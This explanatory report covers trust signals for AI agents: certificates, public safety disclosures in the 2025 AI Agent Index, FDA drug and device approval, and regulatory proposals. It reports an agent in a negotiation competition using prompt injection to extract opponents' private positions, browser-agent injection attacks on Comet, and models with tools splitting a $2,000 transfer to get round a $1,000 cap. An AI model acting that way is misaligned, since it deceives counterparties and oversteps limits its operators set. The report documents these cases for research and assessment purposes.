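# Trust signals for AI agents: evaluation records, certificates and the bodies that issue them

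## What is a trust signal for an AI agent, and what kinds are there?

An AI agent is a deployed system in which a model, usually a large language model, takes actions toward a goal using the tools, instructions and permissions it has been given. A trust signal is a statement about an agent's quality or safety that someone who did not test the agent can rely on. Other fields have well-known trust signals, such as the approval a medicine needs before it can be sold, or the certificate a company earns for managing its information security. No trust signal for AI agents has that standing yet, although private certificates and official standards projects now exist.

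Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs 10,000 valves, and a supplier's agent offers a price and a delivery date. Whether to deal with that agent depends on whether it really acts for the supplier, whether it may commit the supplier to an order of this size, and whether its statements about stock and delivery tend to be true. Companies already use agents on the buying side. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, and the study treats agents on both sides as a near-term extension. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting contracts are binding.

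Talking to an unfamiliar agent is risky even before any contract. PYMNTS also describes a competition, led by MIT researchers, with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high performer used prompt injection, which is text that the other side's model takes for an instruction, to get opposing agents to reveal their private negotiating positions. Reid and colleagues list three grounds for trusting a counterparty: direct knowledge of it, a third party that vouches for it, and its behaviour over repeated dealings, though the counterparty can manipulate that behaviour. A buyer that meets a supplier's agent for the first time has no direct knowledge or history to go on, so it needs a third party to vouch for the agent.

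### The agent and its model

Much of the published evidence about AI safety concerns models, and it may not hold for the agents built on them, because the model is only one part of an agent. Reid and colleagues also include a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and a scaffold, which adds tools, memory and access to services. An operator then decides what the agent is for and what it may access. Two suppliers could therefore build very different agents from the same model, one that can only read out a price list and one that can change prices and confirm orders. *Boiling the Frog*, a safety benchmark for agents, accordingly treats safety as a property of a model in a particular harness and environment (*Boiling the Frog*, 2026).

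*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) shows how much a model's surroundings can affect its behavior. In the experiment, models handled transfers at a simulated bank, where the rules capped a single transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. In one illustrative case, a model was asked to transfer $2,000, described as an internal correction, under three conditions with the same prompt and rules. Without tools, it refused and cited the limit. With a working transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice. When the software blocked forbidden transfers, it tried to send the full amount and failed.

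In text-only cases, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 63% of baseline requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral 7B did so in 0% and 76%. I would not read these rates as estimates for current agents, because the two models are old, the test covers only one task, and Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of some kinds of text-only cases, which does not fit the abstract's claim of perfect compliance. The paired design is the valuable part, because the two conditions differed only in whether the model had tools.

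Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger comparison of six leading models from February 2026, using four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. Some answers came from the bare model and others from the model running in one of three scaffolds. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces for separate model calls, and it lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Part of that drop came from the measurement, because splitting the tasks removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Individual results varied widely. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, so a buyer who knows only the bare model's score cannot tell whether to adjust it up or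 down.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why a model's questionnaire answers may not show how safely it acts as an agent. A typical safety questionnaire gives the model a short description of a dilemma and a few possible answers. A working agent gets a stream of emails, files and chat messages, has to work out which facts matter, and takes actions that have consequences. They concede that whether answers predict behaviour is still an open empirical question.

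However, a result about a model is some evidence about an agent built on it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on its prices, but a stronger model got better ones. At least in that office, the model mattered more for bargaining skill than the instructions did. A buyer should still give a result about the model limited weight until someone tests the agent as deployed.

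### When a signal carries information

*Project Deal* also shows how hard it is to judge an agent's quality from the outside. In two of its four parallel markets, participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more per item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. This was a small pilot with volunteers from one company, but they had seen the finished deals, and someone choosing an agent in advance knows less.

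In a 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'", the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can make a market collapse. Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they all have the same price *p*, and only owners who value their car below *p* will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and ¾*p* to a buyer. That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so trade stops. Real markets seldom collapse so completely, partly because of guarantees, brand names and licences, which Akerlof discussed as remedies. Agent developers still face a similar pressure, because buyers will not pay for careful testing they cannot see.

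Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains when a signal can help. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with a diploma and 1 to everyone else. The diploma requires an amount of schooling, *y*, which costs less able workers *y* and able workers *y*/2. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only able workers gain by getting the diploma, so employers can use it to identify them. If *y* is below 1, everyone gets the diploma and employers learn nothing from it. Similarly, a careless AI developer can write "our agent is safe" as easily as a careful one, but a test is informative if a careless developer would fail it or have to spend much more than a careful one to pass.

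### From the maker's word to the regulator's permission

The most independent signals come from people with the least to gain from a good result. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard reconfirmed in 2025, supplies most of the terms. A statement by the maker or provider is a declaration, which is a first-party activity. If the provider hires an outside consultant or testing firm but keeps control of the work, the activity is still first-party and the result is not an independent opinion. A customer can also run its own tests, but ISO has no special term for the resulting statement.

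For an attestation report, an outside auditor examines an organisation's claims about itself, writes an opinion, and describes the tests and any exceptions. The organisation still plays a large part in framing the claims. "Attestation" also has other meanings. ISO uses it for any statement that something has met its requirements, and Reid and colleagues use it for a verifiable claim about an agent, such as its model version.

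Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets a named standard. Under ISO's definition, the certifier must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. A supplier can go without a certificate and accept the lost business. Regulatory approval comes from a public authority, and where it is required, nobody may sell the product for the stated use without it.

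This order ranks signals by independence, but a more independent signal can still give a buyer less information. For example, a maker's declaration with full test results may be more useful than a certificate that gives only a name and a date. ISO notes that a statement of conformity is not a legal guarantee.

An accreditation body examines the certifiers and laboratories themselves and formally states that they are competent and impartial. Its authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. Accreditation gives the valve buyer a reason to believe the certifier, but it contains no finding about the supplier's agent.

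Buyers also need to check what has been certified, since ISO allows for certifying products, organisations and persons, among other things. ISO 27001, the information-security standard, covers how an organisation runs its processes, so a supplier could hold that certificate and still provide an agent that invents delivery dates. Certifying the engineer who built the agent wouldn't rule this out either. Agentic Mesh's *Trust*, in which Eric Broda and John Miller promote their own framework, takes as its model the product testing of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical goods because fire insurers wanted fewer losses. But an agent does many different things, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for certifying it task by task. Permission to compare products, for example, should not extend to paying for them.

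### Identity, authorisation and evaluation

Several technical projects offer "trust" for agents, but the word covers quite different things: identity (who the agent is and on whose behalf it acts), authorisation (what it may do) and evaluation (how well it behaves). The supplier's agent could prove its identity with a valid cryptographic key, have authority to accept orders up to $50,000, and still promise stock that does not exist.

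The design in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) lets a receiving organisation verify the calling agent's model, tool settings and system prompt (the standing instructions its operator wrote). This can show that the agent is the approved one, but not that the approved agent behaves well. Authorisation checks can also miss violations that span several actions. In the simulated bank, a check on each transfer would have passed both payments of $1,000, although together they broke the rule.

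Identity is also the easier part to supply. ERC-8004, a specification for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, covers identity, reputation and validation separately. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research by Mafrur and Khusumanegara on its early use, which found many registrations but little activity behind them. The richer evidence was concentrated in a small group of agents.

### The agent passport

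In May 2026, Zeeshan Khan, who leads AI product and engineering at the hospitality company Jazzware, proposed a single document to hold all this. His essay, *The Agent Passport*, starts from three existing systems: lists of the components in a piece of software, tracking records for prescription drugs in the United States, and the European Union's digital passports for products. Each attaches a portable record to an item so that later recipients can check it. An agent passport would be a signed record of the same kind, with at least six fields. The entries in the right-hand column are invented for the valve supplier.

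| Field | What it holds | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and lineage | Who built the agent, when, and on which model and version | Built in-house in September, on a named model version |
| Configuration | Its tools, data sources, permitted actions and environments | Reads the stock database, sends quotes, confirms orders |
| Constraints | Forbidden actions, spending limits, required approvals | A manager approves any order over $50,000 |
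| Operator | The responsible legal entity, a contact, and whom to call when things go wrong | The supplier's sales company and a named manager |
| Audit posture | What the agent logs, how long the logs last and who can see them | All messages, for two years |
| Trust signals | Whether anyone has evaluated it, who, against what standard, and when | No independent evaluation |

Other people use the word differently. *ATEP* (Stone, 2026), an individual's draft specification, proposes a passport computed from an agent's work history, including its success rate. Such a record could help the valve buyer, but finishing a job is only part of good behaviour. *Delegation Rights* proposes that certifiers also check that the agent stayed within its authorised limits and left a reviewable record.

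Khan claims that recipients can verify records of this kind without trusting the issuer, but also writes that every such system has an issuer whom the verifier trusts. These claims are consistent only if verifying means checking who signed the record and that nobody has altered it. Whether an evaluation entry is true still depends on the evaluator. Khan expects different parties to sign different fields, with an outside body signing the trust signals.

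That last field is the least developed, because the industry has no agreed meaning for "evaluated for safety". Khan wants the passport to keep a place for such signals and to record when there are none. If the entry reads "no independent evaluation", the valve buyer's company can start with a small order or have a person approve the deal. If the field were missing, the buyer could not tell whether nobody had tested the agent or the supplier had left out a test result.

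## What can a buyer find out about an agent's evaluations today?

For most leading AI agents, a buyer can find out which security standards the company claims to meet, but not how the agent behaved in a safety test. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public evidence on 30 prominent agents, as they stood on December 31, 2025, for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents.

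### How the Index works

The team narrowed 95 candidates to 30. Each agent had to be general-purpose, usable without programming skills, and able to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also needed some sign of wide influence, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 are chat products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, which click through websites for the user. The other 13 are enterprise products, mostly platforms for building agents. The valve supplier's sales agent would be too specialised to qualify, but the platform it was built on might be on the list.

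The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its legal owner. Eight concern safety: guardrails (limits on harmful actions), sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the risks the developer evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and known incidents.

Seven of the authors each filled in certain fields for all 30 agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used only public information and ran no tests on the agents. A field marked "None found" therefore means they found nothing public. The developer may still have run a test and kept the result private, or shown it to large customers in confidence.

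On December 12, 2025, the team sent developers their draft entries and gave them until January 11 to submit corrections. Only 23% replied, and only four of 30 sent substantive comments. Developers had good reason to point out any published safety tests the team had missed, so the invitation makes it less likely that many are missing. But the review period included the year-end holidays, and a company that didn't reply hasn't confirmed that its entry is accurate.

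### Certificates are common and test results are rare

Staufer and colleagues' *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety fields, or 56%. Outside safety, 92 of 1,110 fields were empty, about 8%. A chart in the conference version breaks down the safety gaps by field.

| Safety field | Agents with no public information, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Third-party testing | 22 |
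| Known incidents | 22 |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 |
| Risks evaluated | 19 |
| Sandboxing | 17 |
| Benchmark scores | 15 |
| Guardrails | 9 |
| Bug bounty | 8 |

An empty field for known incidents may mean that there were none to report. Even without that field, slightly more than half of the rest are empty.

The chart differs slightly from the paper's text, and its numbers add up to 133, not 135. In the text, 25 agents have no internal safety results and 23 have no information on third-party testing, compared with 21 and 22 in the chart. Some developers may describe their testing without giving results, which would explain the gap between 25 and 21. The text names only Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex as having documented third-party testing. With the 23 that have no information, that leaves four of the 30 agents unaccounted for. Claude Code may be one of them, because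 its entry cites a test from the security company Gray Swan. On any of these counts, at least two-thirds of the agents have no public information in each field.

The number of agents with their own system card, the document in which a developer reports a system's tests and risks, is less certain. Staufer and colleagues count four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But the list of 30 agents on the AI Agent Index website has no separate entry for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the entry for Claude Code cites a model's card, so a strict count might include only ChatGPT Agent and Codex. Even four is low for products that act with so little supervision. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents reached the highest levels of autonomy, and only the four with cards disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

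Company-level standards are much easier to find. Only five of the 30 agents had none documented. Common standards include ISO 27001 and SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls over customer data. Both cover the company, not its agent's behaviour. Some of the companies behind the other 25 agents may hold no certificate, because the field covers any standard or law a company claims to comply with, including data-protection law.

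Enterprise products, which are the most likely to be behind a supplier's agent, had the largest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, instead gives browser agents the largest share, at 64%. That ranking came from an early version of the paper that had swapped the enterprise and browser labels.

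In the same press release, Staufer says that developers disclose more about capabilities than about safety and calls this "a weaker form of safety washing". The difference is large for product features but much smaller for test results. Developers had published scores on capability benchmarks for coding or computer use for nine agents, and internal safety results for five.

### The best and worst documented agents

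Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but four of those fields refer the reader to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent. The card is still more relevant than a set of chat questions would be, because it includes Gray Swan's test of how well the model resists attacks when it uses tools and a section on the misuse of agents. However, users of Claude Code can choose any Claude model, and someone who chooses a different one gets no safety result from this entry. Models also change quickly, and Gringras's comparison of scaffolds in February 2026 used a newer version, Opus 4.6.

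ChatGPT Agent has the clearer record because OpenAI published a system card for the agent itself. The card reports tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), false statements, unfairness, help with weapons or hacking, and autonomy. The agent asks the user for approval before sensitive steps such as paying.

A buyer has to know which agent it is dealing with before it can look up any evaluation. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website check that a request came from it. For 21 of the agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI. Six use technical signals that imitate a person's browser.

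Manus and OK Computer, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tied for last place, each with information in one of eight safety fields. Manus is also among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. If the counts are consistent, those incidents or concerns were the only safety information a buyer could find about Manus.

Perplexity's Comet is more worrying because it is highly autonomous and has almost no published testing. Once given a task, it proceeds without asking the user for approval. Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party test or benchmark score for Comet itself. They did find reports from outside security researchers, who showed in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious webpage as a command. Other attacks used web addresses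 to extract data from services connected to the browser. Such reports are useful to a buyer, but they depend on whether someone happened to examine the agent, so one with no reported flaws may have attracted less attention.

HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where companies set up agents from templates, is closer to what the valve supplier might use. HubSpot lists SOC 2 and compliance with health-privacy and data-protection law. It also reports that a firm called PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. HubSpot does not publish the method or the results, so a buyer cannot tell whether the test covered the agents or only the software around them.

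### Why no company can report on the whole agent

Some of these gaps would remain even if every company were open, because an agent usually combines the work of several companies. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine of the 13 enterprise products let the customer choose the model. If the valve supplier built its sales agent on such a platform, knowledge of the agent would be divided roughly like this:

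| Company | What it can report | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's training and test results | The supplier's instructions, tools and data |
| Platform | The harness, the default guardrails and the controls on offer | How each customer will use the agent, and how the model maker trained the model |
| Supplier | The agent's instructions, its stock database and its order limits | The inner workings of the model and the platform |

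Staufer and colleagues describe an agent of this kind as a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it, neither of which fully controls the other's part or knows what is in it. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. Browser agents also involve the owners of the websites they work on, who may have no relationship with the developer.

The supplier could still test the finished agent without understanding the model. For example, it could send 1,000 trial enquiries and count how often the agent promises stock that does not exist. But the supplier may lack the skill to test for prompt injection, and a later update to the model or the platform could make its results out of date. The supplier also has little reason to publish a bad result.

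This explanation only partly fits the published cards. The four systems that Staufer and colleagues list as having a card all come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which build both the model and the product. However, OpenAI also builds both for its Atlas browser, which is not one of the four. A company that controls the whole product can publish a full report, but it may choose not to.

### What outside testers can see

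An independent tester could supply some of the missing evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed third-party assessment in December 2025 at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It found that assessments often covered only the models, and seldom the companies' safety practices or the controls on their platforms.

Most testers had the same access as ordinary users, who can send requests and read the answers. A few got access before release, and some government institutes also saw a model's written reasoning or internal company documents. A tester with ordinary access could count an agent's wrong delivery dates, but couldn't check the developer's claims about its own tests or find out whether the developer had held back bad results.

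Public reports of outside testing often lack detail. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them, and many leave out details of the method. Without this information, a buyer cannot judge the test or ask the tester about it.

The quality of the tests varies too. According to Brundage and colleagues, benchmarks can contain poor questions, measure something other than what they are meant to, or include material the model has already seen in training. Red-teaming results depend on the skill of the people trying to make the system misbehave. Companies and testers also rarely publish a substantive threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Without one, a reader cannot tell which dangers a clean result rules out.

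Testers depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They usually work under confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they cover and what they publish. A favourable report may therefore be honest and still cover only what the developer was willing to have tested. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. They know these arrangements well, but their organisations could gain from the larger auditing industry the paper proposes.

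Scrutiny of model makers had improved by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems, and METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. But a company choosing between enterprise platforms would learn little from these assessments.

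### How quickly the evidence ages

Most third-party assessments test a system only once. Companies often update their systems without giving testers access to the new version, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The Index has the same limitation. Its website still presents the 2025 edition, so a buyer who consults it in December 2026 is reading entries almost a year old. The paper was revised during 2026. Between the February version and the conference version, the number of agents with known incidents or concerns rose from five to eight, and the number of empty fields across all categories rose from 198 to 227. Both versions describe the end of 2025, so these changes are corrections and do not show that agents became less safe or developers more secretive.

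Comparing it with the previous edition does not give a reliable trend either. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems at the end of 2024 and found public information on internal safety evaluations for five (7.5%) and on external ones for six (9%). A year later, out of 30 systems, five (17%) had public information on internal evaluations and three (10%) on external ones. But the first edition included 18 academic projects, while the second concentrated on popular products and large developers, which publish more about safety, so the change in selection could account for the whole increase.

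## How does drug and device approval work, and would it suit AI agents?

A drug is "FDA-approved" when the US Food and Drug Administration has examined the maker's evidence and decided that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. Drug makers pay for most of the testing, as AI developers do. But a drug maker cannot sell the drug until the FDA accepts the results, while an AI developer can usually start selling without publishing any.

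American drug makers once had much the same freedom. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, recounts how the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid strep medicine in 1937 after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and over 100 people died. A 1938 law required makers to submit evidence of safety before sale and gave the FDA 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that a drug works and extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days.

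### From the laboratory to the label

A maker first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. The FDA requires the animal and toxicity data before any trial on people. Trials then usually run in three phases. The typical figures below come from the FDA and two online guides, Achievable's *Phases of drug approval* and TrialSearch's *What Are the Phases of Clinical Trials?*

| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
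|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred people with the condition | See whether the drug works and note side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 people with the condition | Confirm the benefit and find less common side effects | 25–30% |

At these rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Because most candidates fail, patients can learn something about a drug from the fact that it passed.

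Before a phase 3 trial starts, the maker has to name the trial's endpoint, the outcome that will show whether the drug worked, such as the share of patients alive after five years. Otherwise the maker could measure 20 outcomes and report the best one. Even if the drug did nothing, at least one of 20 independent outcomes would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing the usual 5% significance test.

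The maker then submits its trial data, and FDA staff review it themselves. If they approve the drug, they also approve a label that lists the drug's uses, doses and warnings. The maker may promote the drug only for those uses, although doctors can prescribe it for others.

Trials can still miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of finding no cases. The FDA therefore keeps collecting safety reports after a drug goes on sale, and it can require new warnings or withdraw its approval. Manufacturers sometimes act before the FDA does. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

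### Clearing a device because it resembles an older one

Many medical devices reach the market by an easier route, the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the law. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA then "clears" the device, which is a weaker finding than approval. High-risk devices generally need full approval, and a procedure called De Novo covers new kinds of device with no suitable predicate.

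Nearly all medical AI takes the easier route, 510(k). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts about 1,600 authorised devices, most of them cleared through 510(k) rather than approved. In the second quarter of 2026, 84 of 86 new authorisations came through 510(k) and two through De Novo, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

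UpDoc, a program that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, is close to being an AI agent. Patients tell it their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat, and it gives them instructions, including their next dose. But it has little freedom, because a clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting doses, and the software calculates each dose from those rules. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the program locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

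The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc in under three months because it was similar to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that lacks UpDoc's voice and chat interface. Both products fall under a rule written for lung-function calculators. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on usability tests and software documentation. It does not identify a language model, so a hospital that reads it cannot tell which model talks to its patients or how often that model misunderstands them.

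McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had won the first clearance for medical software with patient-facing language models. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, could not establish whether the announcement referred to this clearance or a newer one. Innolitics thinks the fixed dosing rules probably explain why similarity was enough. If so, the model is unlikely to invent a dose, but it could still pass a wrong blood-sugar reading to the calculator.

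Clearance by similarity can let small increases in error add up over generations of products. Suppose a calculator gives a wrong dose in 1% of cases, and each successor passes if its error rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above that of its predicate. The tenth successor could then be wrong in 3% of cases, even though every successor passed its comparison. According to UpDoc's filing, d-Nav had no design-related recall, but d-Nav also reached the market by comparison with an earlier product.

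Similarity would be an even poorer guide for AI agents, because a small change can have a large effect. In the simulated bank that Yu and colleagues used, adding a transfer tool was enough to turn a refusal into a violation.

### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the main guidance took years to appear.

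The FDA is considering having generative AI devices tested roughly as medical boards test doctors. Eglovitch (2026) explains in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency normally expects a maker to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Generative AI may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for this. A maker would instead run benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm the results under realistic conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists five methods for confirming the results, and each has an equivalent for the valve supplier's sales agent.

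| Method | In medicine | For the sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes real inputs from past patients | It answers last year's enquiries |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases without affecting care | It drafts quotes that nobody sends |
| Standardised patients | People play patients from a script | Staff pose as buyers |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how it handled real cases | Sales managers grade its quotes |
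| Prospective study | Researchers follow new cases under a set plan | It handles new orders under a set plan |

The amount of evidence required could depend on how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and on how much harm a wrong output could do. An agent that reads out a price list would need far less testing than one that confirms $50,000 orders. But Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz adds that endpoints and sample sizes are also open questions.

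Agents are hard to evaluate because knowledge about them is divided between the model's developer and the company that builds the product. Two of the FDA's ideas address this problem. First, the device maker would have to test the finished device as people will use it, so a good result for the underlying model would not be enough. Second, the model's developer could file information about the model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to that file with the developer's permission. But filing would be voluntary, and if a developer declined, both the FDA and the device maker would have little information about the model.

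The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before and has been reluctant to make it. A separate pilot, TEMPO, already goes further by letting selected makers of digital health devices use their products in care before authorisation. Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the FDA may also choose not to enforce rules on informed consent and ethics review. The FDA has named Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, as the first participant, and plans to admit up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. Participants must collect and report data on how their devices perform. The data may reveal problems that no benchmark would, but patients will already be using the devices when those problems are found.

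The discussion paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports weighing independence against consequences but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

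### What would carry over to agents

Drug approval is informative mainly because the FDA can block a sale, influences what evidence the maker collects, and approves a product for a defined use. All three would be harder to apply to AI agents, though not equally so.

A veto is easiest to enforce when there are few sellers. Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, but almost any business can turn one into an agent by adding instructions and tools. A regulator that had to approve every supplier's sales agent would face a huge queue, and many businesses would probably skip approval. A veto over sales also doesn't cover agents that developers use only internally, which can do damage without being sold.

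Agreeing on the tests in advance would be easier to apply to AI agents, and it would fix a fault in current practice. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers can influence what outside testers examine and publish. If a developer had to register its test plan beforehand and report every result, it could not leave out the bad ones. A private certifier could require this without any new law.

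Only some agents can have a defined use. UpDoc has one narrow job, but no trial could cover everything a browser agent might do. Narrower agents are easier than drugs to restrict to their tested use. A drug maker cannot stop doctors from prescribing its product for other uses, but an operator can block an agent from any transaction outside the tested range.

A model update can also change an agent overnight, whereas a pill keeps its formula for years. The FDA already lets device makers agree on a plan for some future changes in advance, and UpDoc has one. Agents also face people who try to make them fail. Few drugs face a similar problem, except antibiotics, to which bacteria evolve resistance. A trial that measures average performance provides little evidence of how an agent would handle a determined attacker.

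Finally, doctors broadly agree on what counts as a good outcome for many diseases, but there is no such agreement for AI agents in general. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators should judge safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether systems work. An agent that refused every order would pass many safety tests but be useless to the valve buyer. One that invented delivery dates could pass a test for dangerous content and still halt a factory's production.

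### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Calls for drug-style approval of AI grew again in late 2026. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, made the proposal in October. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Hinton said drug makers spend around $1 billion to convince the FDA, and AI companies should face at least the same requirement. On December 4, the Future of Life Institute proposed an *AI Threat Prevention Act* that would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

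*Certified Safe* gives a more detailed design, based mainly on aircraft certification. A company would need permission to train any model above a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a document stating the conditions under which the company could deploy the model.

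The best argument for such a veto is that the people at risk often have no say in the purchase. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims will not have chosen the model or had a chance to inspect it. Companies also know far more about their models than governments do, and a veto gives them a strong reason to share that knowledge. Voluntary disclosure has not produced this evidence, as the gaps in the AI Agent Index show. Even an imperfect approval process would leave useful records. AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024) notes that requiring documentation can give authorities a legal basis for acting later.

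The main objection is that a regulator's veto protects the public only if its tests are good. Poor tests would still delay releases while giving people a false sense of security. The FDA can check whether patients live longer, but an AI regulator would have to predict how a general-purpose model will behave across millions of tasks. *Certified Safe* concedes that it is hard to write a complete list of requirements and to design reliable experiments for each one. It also warns that a computation threshold may not separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that regulation could slow innovation.

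Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria, and prefers to apply existing laws to AI in each industry. For the valve supplier's agent, that would mean contract and consumer law. Such laws can compensate a buyer for a broken promise, but they work only after the harm has happened, and courts cannot reverse catastrophic harm.

Other proposals fall between a veto and existing law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies define hazard levels, as they do for dangerous pathogens, and place independent examiners inside AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) predicted that the industry and the administration would move towards a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government oversight.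 According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave to US lawmakers would let the government act against a model only when it posed an imminent, catastrophic risk.

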